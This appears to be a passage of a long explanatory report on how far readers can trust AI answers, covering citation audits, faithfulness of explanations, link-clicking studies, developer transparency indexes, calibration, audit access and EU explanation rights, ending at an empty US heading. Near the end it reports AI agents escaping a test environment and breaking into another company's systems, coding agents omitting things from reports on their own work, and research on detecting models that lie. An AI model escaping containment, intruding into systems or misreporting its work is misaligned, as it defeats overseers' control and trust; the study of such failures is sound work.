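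Sets can also be too long to help. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes sets of diagnoses built both to include the right one and to limit the harm from wrong decisions. They contained on average 6.2 of the 8 possible diagnoses for skin images and 4.4 of the 5 labels for diabetic eye disease. A doctor who learns only that two of the eight skin conditions are unlikely has learned little. The paper uses its sets mainly to choose what to do next, and in one test it added the option of referring the patient to someone else. That cut the estimated loss from 1.08 to between 0.28 and 0.40, depending on the penalty assigned to a referral. At the lowest penalty, the system referred every patient.

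## Sources and explanations: whether they support the answer and how readers use them

A line such as "salary on file: $41,000, from last year's payslip" would let the refused applicant find the lender's mistake without a confidence figure, because they know what they earn now. The main argument for showing sources is that readers can check them, whereas they usually have to take a confidence figure on trust. End-users in Smith and colleagues' survey valued sources more than builders and policymakers did. But the argument assumes that the source supports the answer and that somebody looks at it, and often at least one of these assumptions is false.

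### How a citation audit works

A citation audit tests whether an answer's sources support it. Suppose a chatbot writes, "You can pause your loan payments for 30 days, and this won't affect your credit score," with a link to the lender's website. The auditor splits the sentence into two claims, opens the link and looks for a passage that supports each one. If the page describes the 30-day pause but doesn't mention credit scores, the first claim passes and the second fails.

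Auditors need rules for judging whether a source supports a claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) compares clinical claims with quotations from medical guidelines, and its judge may use only the quotation. A claim that conflicts with the quotation on one point counts as contradicted, even if the rest is correct. A true claim can therefore fail because its source doesn't mention it, and an error in the source can let a false claim pass.

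Long answers can contain dozens of citations, so most audits now use AI models as judges. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a program pairs each cited sentence with its link, fetches the page and scores the pair. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared AI judges' decisions on whether a source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Six judges disagreed on 378 decisions, 263 of them about relevance. They most often split over sources that covered the right topic but got the facts wrong.

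*GANDR* (2026) tested an AI judge against two people with legal training, who labelled 148 claims without seeing its verdicts. They also questioned about 80% of the claims the judge flagged, and the judge flagged about 88% of the claims they questioned. The sample had equal numbers of each of the judge's four verdicts. Ordinary answers probably contain a larger share of claims that the judge passes, which include all the faults it misses, so it may miss a larger share of faults in practice. The test also can't detect claims that the program dropped when it split up the answer.

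### Medical answers and news

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) put 800 common medical questions to seven models and used an audit called SourceCheckup to check 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. The cited sources failed to fully support between 50% and 90% of answers. GPT-4o with web search did comparatively well, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported and nearly half its answers were not fully supported. Doctors' independent assessments backed up these results.

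The unsupported statements probably cluster in the same answers. If each answer had five statements and 30% of statements were unsupported at random, only about 17% of answers would be fully supported, but more than half of GPT-4o's were. A reader who finds one bad citation therefore has good reason to check the others in that answer.

For news, the main audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC. Professional journalists judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists came from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and worked in 14 languages (ASIS International, *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*). At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy errors in 20% (EBU, 2025). Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers,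 largely because of its sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

The results were somewhat better than in a BBC study earlier in 2025. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026. Developers have released much stronger models since both audits, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

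### Three ways a citation can fail

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Here is how a problem of each kind might appear in the lender's refusal letter, which gives the applicant's salary as $41,000.

| Fault | Example | Does opening the source reveal it? | Does comparing it with the claim reveal it? |
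|---|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The letter cites a payslip that nobody submitted | Yes | – |
| The source does not support the claim | The payslip shows $48,000 | No | Yes |
| The source is unreliable or out of date | The payslip shows $41,000 but is a year old | No | No |

Invented sources have become rare in some tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) checked 5,140 legal citations from 15 models and found that 1.6% referred to laws that don't exist. The worst model invented 5.8% of its citations. Invented references have also entered published research, so an AI system can now cite a real paper that relies on a source that doesn't exist. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) reports that an audit in *The Lancet* found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers. That is only about four in every 100,000 references,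 but the rate has risen more than twelvefold since 2023.

Real sources that don't support the claim are a much bigger problem. In the Colombian test, 45.2% of citations pointed to a real law that didn't say what the model claimed. GPT-5.4 got 90.3% of its citations right, while the weakest model got 23.1%. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) found a similar pattern in answers to biomedical research questions. An AI judge rated 3,342 real papers that DeepSeek-V4 cited and found that 41% supported the claim, 46% partly supported it and 13% were the wrong paper. A second AI judge put the share of wrong papers at 8%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support elsewhere in the papers.

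The third fault, using a source that doesn't apply to the case, is the hardest to find because the source can be genuine and accurately reported. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a US court rule that allows 30 days to file an appeal. A chatbot can cite this rule correctly, but its advice may be wrong for the person asking, because a different provision allows 60 days when the federal government is a party. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), an audit of Chinese legal reports, therefore scores whether a source applies to the case as well as whether it exists and says what the report claims.

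An authoritative source can be out of date. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, scored 1,517 references that nine AI assistants gave in July 2025. References from Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS had the third-highest score for authority, 3.02 out of 4, but the lowest for timeliness, 1.76. One researcher did the initial scoring and then agreed on the results with the other, so small differences between assistants mean little.

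### Whether the displayed reasons produced the answer

Many AI answers include reasons, and readers often take these as an account of how the system reached its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 16 people think aloud while they used ChatGPT. Nine thought its explanations were at least somewhat faithful to how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this.

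An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have produced that answer. Reasoning written before an answer can affect it, because the model uses that text as input when generating the rest. But the model might have given the same answer without those steps, and something else in the prompt might have affected the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Training a model to write clear, convincing explanations doesn't ensure that they mention everything that affected the answer.

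Kim and colleagues showed how easily a model can justify an answer it did not choose. For each of 12 factual questions, they asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and why the wrong answer was correct. It explained both, and the explanations resembled what it wrote when asked only the question. Nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained no internal contradiction. A reader who saw only one of these would have had no sign that the researchers had picked the answer.

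To find out what an answer depends on, someone has to change a possible cause and see whether the answer changes. Ozturk and Aydiner did this with their own company's system in September 2026. In each of five cases, they changed a value in a source document and asked the system about it, and the answer gave the new value. This suggests that the system was using the source and not just repeating what it had learned in training. But five cases are weak evidence, because a system that followed the source only 55% of the time would still get all five right about once in 20 attempts. The team also didn't finish the test it had planned.

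Other systems seem to add sources after writing the answer. Ozturk and Aydiner cite a 2025 study in which up to 57% of citations did not reflect what the model had relied on. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who traced what happens inside a model that retrieves documents before answering. Whether that model added a citation was a separate matter from where the statement had come from, so a citation alone didn't show that the model had used the passage.

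If a model finds a source only after making a statement, that matters little to someone who just wants to know whether the statement is true, as long as the source supports it. But it may matter a lot to an applicant or auditor who wants to know why the lender refused a loan. Suppose the refusal letter gives low income as the reason and cites a payslip that confirms it, but the estimate was low mainly because of the applicant's postcode. The explanation would be false even though the payslip supports the statement about income. The auditor could discover this by running the application again with only the postcode changed.

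### Whether people open the links

People rarely open the sources cited in Google's AI summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb et al., 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to search pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. The study counted only the first three sources in each summary, so the true rate for cited sources may be a little higher.

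People say they click far more often than browsing data shows. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links. Even if that third clicked on only one summary in ten, the overall rate would be above 3%. The survey covered several countries and the browsing data only one, but that is unlikely to explain the gap. The same doubt about self-reports applies to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), in which chatbot users were more likely than search or social media users to say they clicked through to verify the news.

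People click references more when their task is to judge an answer, though still not often. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, but their click rate was only about 12%. The students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. Explanations may also discourage checking, as marked reasoning steps seemed to do in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment.

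Leaving a link unopened can be sensible, since most searches aren't important enough to spend a minute checking. It becomes a problem if people trust an answer more just because it has a link.

### Trust in links that nobody has checked

Links raise trust, and bad links seem to raise it as much as good ones. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment in which 4,927 US adults rated Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. People who saw the answers with links trusted them more than people who saw the same text without links, by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale. Replacing one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one changed trust by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

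The effect of links is small, and the other links in those answers still worked, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to an entirely false list. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, came closer to testing that. They gave a chatbot's answers zero, one or five citations, some of which were random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because of what they found or because people who already had doubts were more likely to check.

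Trust ratings don't show whether people make better decisions. The best evidence on that comes from the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which 308 people each answered eight difficult yes-or-no or two-option questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The links were real and relevant, and the pages tended to be accurate. The last column below estimates how well people would do if Theta were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way.

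| What came with the answer | People right when Theta was right | People right when Theta was wrong | Right overall, Theta 50% accurate | Right overall, Theta 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% | 48% | 72% |
| Links | 73% | 32% | 53% | 69% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 23% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Links alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Even so, on these figures, links alone do better than links with an explanation only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, the extra agreement with right answers outweighs the extra agreement with wrong ones. This calculation counts every error equally, so it isn't enough to decide which design is better for a doctor choosing a drug dose.

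When Theta was wrong and had provided links, opening one helped, but most people who did so still ended up with the wrong answer. They were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't click and 20% for people who saw no links. Those who clicked but still got it wrong may not have found the relevant passage, or may have opened a page that didn't settle the question. The experiment doesn't establish why people who left the links unopened did slightly better than people who saw none.

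### Contradictions on the page

Readers can spot some warning signs without opening a source. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it listed, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't.

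Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect such contradictions and highlight them. That seems worthwhile, given that 70% of people accepted an answer that the text beside it disproved. But the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may have made people more suspicious for other reasons. An explanation can also be consistent and wrong, as the other nine were, so highlighting contradictions might make unmarked explanations seem more reliable than they are.

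### Are sources better than confidence scores?

A source can show readers what is wrong with an answer, as the old payslip does, while a confidence score of 60% shows only that something might be wrong. Readers can also check a single source immediately, but they need a long record of answers to test whether confidence scores are calibrated. Kim and colleagues' results for links alone also compare well with those of experiments in which people followed misleading confidence scores.

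But checking takes time. In the same experiment, people who clicked spent about a minute longer on a question and were right 60% of the time, compared with 49% for those who didn't. If clicking caused the whole difference, each additional right answer took roughly nine and a half minutes of checking. That is worthwhile for a medical decision but not for a quiz. The earlier rule for when to check assumed that a check always finds an error. In this experiment it often didn't, so the benefit has to be multiplied by the chance that the reader finds the error and corrects it.

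Checking also depends on the reader. The applicant can compare a salary with a payslip in seconds and has a strong reason to do so, while a patient may face a long clinical guideline in a foreign language or behind a paywall. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that such readers may lack the time, access or knowledge to verify an answer, and that they are left to do this work after they have received a convenient reply.

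Developers can make answers easier to check. *Verifiable by Construction* examines answers that quote the passage behind each clinical claim. A program can confirm that the quotation appears in the source, so the reader only has to judge whether it supports the claim. A deployer can also audit citations before readers see them, so that each reader doesn't have to repeat the check. Neither method will reveal an outdated source unless someone also checks its date, so the date should appear beside the quotation.

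The confidence a chatbot expresses can help readers decide which sources to open. Sohn, Hong and Park tested this in a pilot study with six people (*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, presented at a workshop in November 2025). Participants answered quiz questions with a chatbot's help. Half its answers began with "I'm not sure", and half had a link to an unrelated page. Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers that expressed doubt and 30% of those that didn't. After opening it, they adopted 58% of the answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

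Sohn and colleagues also report that expressing doubt reduced adoption more when the source was unrelated (by 10 percentage points) than when it matched (by 7), a difference of about two answers out of 60. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. Together they imply that people who didn't open the source adopted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a matching one, although they had no obvious way to tell the two apart. The increase in checking is therefore worth testing in a larger experiment before anyone bases a design on it.

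Li and Aral's experiment shows a risk of combining the two. Some participants saw statements highlighted in green if a web search supported them and in orange if it found conflicting evidence or nothing relevant. The highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points overall, even though some of it was favourable, and people spent about five seconds less on each answer. They had no links to open, so they could do little with the warning except trust the answer less. By contrast, a loan officer who sees "71%, based on a salary recorded last year" can ask for a new payslip.

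## Document studies: what developers publish and what auditors can check

A payslip can show a loan officer that one estimate is wrong, but not how often the system is wrong. A lender that buys its model from another company can learn this only from what the developer has published, or from an auditor who can find out more.

### How much developers disclose

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, uses 100 indicators to score companies that build large general-purpose models. Each indicator measures whether the company discloses something specific, such as a log of changes to the model or the amount of water used in training it. The 13 companies in the 2025 edition scored 41 on average, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any year, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

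The 17-point fall since 2024 probably overstates how much companies changed. The index team tightened or replaced many indicators in 2025. It also scored four companies for the first time, at 14, 14, 26 and 32. Without them, the average would be about 49. But some companies did stop publishing some information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AI21 Labs, which in 2024 disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model but in 2025 did not. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so a score partly reflects how much effort a company put into the index.

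Every indicator counts equally, although a lender would care far more about the change log than about water use. The most worrying results for the lender concern tests. Companies usually publish scores for their models' abilities, but Wan and colleagues found that they often leave out details an outsider would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without being able to answer new ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers of the most capable models rarely publish results on tests of responsible AI, such as tests of fairness and privacy.

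Thousands of smaller developers publish models on the website Hugging Face, usually with less documentation. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 32,111 model cards (documents that each describe one model) on the site in October 2022. More than half of the models had no card, but those with one accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to identify the sections in each card.

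| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers left out the sections on limitations and evaluation, which would help a lender most. Writing time alone doesn't explain the omissions, because one of the researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and each took about 40 minutes. But describing a model's limits properly also requires someone to have tested them.

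There is little sign of improvement since. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found technical limitations documented for 16.74% of Hugging Face models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.76%. It used a different method, so the similarity to the 2022 figure may be a coincidence. In the 100 cards that *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined, developers often mentioned limitations, bias and safety tests but rarely described them in depth, so having a section on a topic is a low standard. A detailed account of a test also doesn't show that the test was good. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard format for reporting tests, warns that developers may present complete paperwork as proof of quality.

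### The missing calibration curves

A calibration curve plots a model's confidence against the share of its answers that are right. It might show that only 70% of the answers given at 90% confidence are correct. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included such curves. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no calibration measurements in ten developers' reports on later major models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the reports gave accuracy on factual questions, but none compared it with confidence. The survey doesn't cover newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, whose developers may have published calibration measurements.

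Hu and colleagues want developers to resume publishing calibration curves, partly because the training that makes a model helpful and safe can damage its calibration, and the curves would show the damage. They also argue that product builders need reliable confidence figures to decide when to pass a case to a human, even if users never see the figures. This is their reply to the objection that users want the best answer, not a hedged one.

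A published calibration curve would help a lender decide which models are worth testing. The lender would still need its own test, because a model can be well calibrated on one task and badly on another.

### Right on average or right every time

A correct accuracy figure can still mislead because it doesn't show how errors are distributed, which affects how to handle them. Suppose payslips come in ten equally common formats, and two systems each read 90% of payslips correctly. System D always reads nine formats correctly and always misreads the tenth. System E has an independent 10% chance of misreading any payslip on each run. If a lender runs every payslip through each system four times, D will be right all four times for 90% of payslips, but E for only 66% (0.9⁴). The lender can send D's bad format to a person, and can catch many of E's errors by comparing repeated runs.

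*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such averages hide. It tested 18 models on 136 groups of four similar questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photo have no steam rising from them. Each model answered each question six times.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on four tries at one question | Right on all 16 tries at a group (four per question) |
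|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The last two columns are estimates from the six answers to each question. If a model got five of the six right, only five of the 15 ways to choose four answers leave out the wrong one, so it scores one-third on that question. The researchers multiply the scores of a group's four questions, so one wrong answer among the 24 cuts the group's score from 100% to 33%, which is why the last column falls so steeply. On average, about half of the shortfall in that column came from questions a model always got wrong, as system D did, and half from questions it got right only some of the time, as system E did.

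The models would probably do better on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers, who work at Google, kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during development. Individual people got 90.8% right when they answered one question from each group. About three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images. The text-only questions are more relevant to a lender whose system reads typed forms, and on those the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on the strictest measure.

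Test scores also need error bars. GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% has a margin of ±1.5 points, which is a 95% confidence interval. If the researchers repeated the test many times with new questions of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the model's true score. For n independent answers and a share p that are right, the margin is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

GPT-6.2 Astra gave 3,264 answers, so this formula gives a margin of only ±0.5 points. But six answers to one question tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than answers to six different questions. Kelly and colleagues allowed for this by treating each group of questions as a unit, which made the margin three times as wide. A buyer who sees very narrow error bars should ask whether the developer did the same.

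Error bars also show when a ranking is unreliable. On the strictest measure, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 86.9% (±5.2) and Gemini 4 Neon 85.8% (±5.8), so the test can't show which is more reliable. The bars cover only chance variation in which questions were asked and how the model answered them. They would be no wider if the answer key were wrong or the model had seen the questions in training.

### What auditors can test with different access

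Published documents rarely settle such doubts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information seldom includes exact test conditions or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. An auditor's access determines what they can add. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) describe three kinds of access in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, and the table applies them to the lender.

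| Access | What the auditor can examine | Claims it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | The system's answers to inputs the auditor chooses | Accuracy, consistency across runs, differences between groups of applicants |
| Model internals ("white-box") | The model's weights and the activity inside the network | Whether an answer really came from the input the auditor sent |
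| Company records ("outside-the-box") | Code, data, internal test results and logs | Which version made a decision, whether the company left out bad results, whether appeals work |

Suppose the lender says its AI "treats men and women equally". This claim is too vague to test because it includes no conditions or standard to meet. So the auditor and the lender agree on a more precise version: "For applicants with similar finances, version 3 drafts approvals for men and women at rates within 3 percentage points of each other."

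The auditor writes 400 realistic applications, randomly labels half as coming from men and half from women, and submits them. The system approves 120 of the men (60%) and 104 of the women (52%). The gap is 8 points with a margin of error of about ±10, so the true gap could be from 18 points in favour of men to 2 in favour of women. With 4,000 applications and the same approval rates, the margin would shrink to about ±3, the gap would be between 5 and 11 points, and the claim would fail.

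*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates a claim and its evidence from the argument that connects them. The argument here is that, because the auditor assigned the labels at random, the two groups of applications differ systematically only in the applicant's sex, and chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

This part of the audit needs many queries but no access to the model's internals. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found the same pattern in simulated audits of small models. Increasing queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the auditor's analysis program was large enough. Adding access to internals reduced the error by only 1 to 3 points.

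A dishonest lender could have hidden a gap from the auditor by returning answers the model had given to other applications. Goyal and colleagues also simulated this. Auditors who saw only the model's final yes or no could do no better than guess which answers were false (an AUC of 0.5), however many queries they made. Seeing the score behind each decision and the activity inside the network raised the average AUC to about 0.7. That is too low to accuse anyone based on one answer, but an auditor could combine the results of many.

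To test whether the lender itself treats men and women equally, the auditor needs a log of final decisions. Loan officers can overrule the drafts, so querying the system or inspecting its internals doesn't show what happened to real applicants. Since the lender keeps that log, the auditor should also compare a sample of entries with the letters applicants received.

More access does not always produce better evidence. In their third test, Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise when a large language model was lying. With 3,000 example conversations but no access to the model's internal layers, the detectors reached an AUC of 0.90. Adding access to one internal layer raised it to 0.98. But on kinds of lie that were not in the training data, the average AUC fell to 0.67 even with full access, and for one kind of lie the extra access made detection worse. An auditor who tested a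 detector only on the kinds of lie it was trained on would greatly overestimate how well it detects others.

### Evidence from the wrong case

Auditors who get access to a model's internals also have to interpret what they find. Interpretability tools are meant to describe what activity inside a network represents, for example by attaching the label "transparency" to a pattern that appears when a model processes certain text. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested whether such evidence improves audit reports. The auditor was a small language model that reported what 60 passages of AI law and policy required. It always received the passage, but the additional evidence varied. In one version, the interpretability evidence came from a different passage, and the auditor was not told. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5.

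| Additional evidence | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage's wording | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Interpretability evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Interpretability evidence from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Interpretability evidence alone resulted in less useful reports than simple notes did. Using both resulted in slightly more useful reports than notes alone, but the combined package also contained far more material, which may explain the improvement.

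The reports based on the wrong evidence are the most worrying. All 60 got the worst possible score for misuse, but 39 still scored at least 4 for correctness because the auditor could read the passage for itself. Only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. Someone who checked only whether the conclusions were sensible would therefore have approved many reports whose evidence was worthless. Counting citations would not have exposed the problem either, since reports cited about ten pieces of evidence on average whether or not the interpretability evidence was relevant.

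Yoo did not test human auditors, who might have noticed the mismatch. The task also gave interpretability evidence little chance to help, because the passage already contained the answer, whereas in the lender's audit, internals could reveal a substituted answer that no other evidence would. Other auditors can still use the same check. If an auditor would write the same report after seeing network activity from another applicant's case, the activity evidence isn't supporting the conclusions.

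### Reasons for secrecy, and replies

Developers have some good reasons to withhold information. Goyal and colleagues mention trade secrets and personal data, and note that even ordinary queries can help someone copy a model, extract its training data or get around its safeguards. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private to keep them out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking most of the answer key.

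These reasons don't justify every omission. A calibration curve or an error rate for self-employed applicants reveals very little about how to build a model. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the transparency index covers, though IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest developers want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. If so, many omissions result from weak incentives, and better ways to protect secrets would not fix them.

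Brundage and colleagues propose showing information that does need protection to auditors but not to the public. Part of the audit team could read sensitive records at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise records that are too sensitive even for those auditors to read. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers in similar ways. The AI summaries are the weakest part of the plan, given how much coding agents left out of reports on their own work. An auditor should first test the summarising system on records whose contents they know.

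Goyal and colleagues suggest negotiating over kinds of access, so that a company that won't open up its model might allow more queries instead. That would work for measuring the gap in approval rates, but not for detecting substituted answers, where extra queries alone didn't help.

Confidential audits also require outsiders to trust the auditor. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties, stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the industry. They define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. At the highest level, which is not yet feasible, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

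After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers recently spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident under much narrower terms. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A public summary of any audit should therefore list the questions the auditor could ask, the access they had and the kinds of information the company removed.

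## Law and legal argument: what deployers and affected people are entitled to know

Developers choose most of what they publish about their models. European Union law will soon require some of them to tell a lender that uses their system how accurate it is and when it is likely to fail. The law already gives some people who are refused a loan a right to an explanation and a human review. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much an explanation helps someone challenge a decision, and they have little evidence to settle the question.

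### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. It calls the company that puts such a system on the market the provider. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* lists what the provider's instructions must tell the deployer, including:

- the system's purpose
- how accurate it was in tests, by what measures, and what could change that
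- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse
- how people should oversee the system
- how to collect and interpret its logs, where relevant

The instructions must also cover, "when appropriate", the system's performance for particular groups and the input data it needs. A lender could therefore expect to learn the error rate for self-employed applicants, though a provider might dispute that this is appropriate. Article 13 also requires, "where applicable", information that helps deployers interpret the output. It doesn't mention calibration, but a lender could argue that nobody can interpret "71%" without knowing how often such estimates are right.

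The applicant's rights are in *Article 86*. Under the European Commission's text, people can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers decisions that a human makes based on an AI's output, so a lender can't avoid it by having a loan officer sign the letter. But it doesn't entitle the applicant to have the decision reviewed.

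The right also applies only where no other EU law provides it. An article from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that this may limit the right's practical effect. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The provision itself doesn't include this requirement, and courts may have to decide whether it applies.

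In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives two dates for Article 13.

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Article 13 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Creditworthiness, recruitment, education | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws listed in Annex I | Medical devices, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

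The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date in the amended timetable. Even so, Article 86 may not yet cover existing systems, because another clause in the EUR-Lex text exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, the clause means that a lender using today's system does not have to give explanations under Article 86 until at least December 2027, and could delay longer by not changing the design significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

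### The right to contest an automated decision

For now, applicants can get more from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents or the law allows them, as State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues explain in *The explanation dialogues* (2025). A lender that relies on a contract or on consent must let the applicant have a human intervene, put their side of the case and contest the decision.

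In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly and held that a credit score can itself be a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender whose loan officers read every AI draft but nearly always send it may therefore still fall under Article 22, even though the word "solely" seems to exclude such a lender.

Scholars have long argued over whether people have a right to an explanation, because Article 22 doesn't mention one and the recital that does is an introductory passage that isn't binding on its own. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court addressed what companies must explain. As SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts, an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The customer asked the firm behind the assessment how it had reached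 its result, and an Austrian court found the firm's answer inadequate.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. The company cannot meet this duty just by handing over the algorithm or describing every step in the calculation. The refused applicant would at least learn from a proper answer that the estimate relied on a recorded salary.

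Software-generated explanations may not meet this standard. Shortly before the judgment, State and colleagues showed legal experts explanations of a credit decision produced by several common methods. In nine questionnaires and six interviews, the experts found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. The researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR.

Since 20 November 2026, people in France who are refused credit after an automated analysis have had the right to ask for an explanation and a human review, according to La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026).

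### Credit notices in the United States

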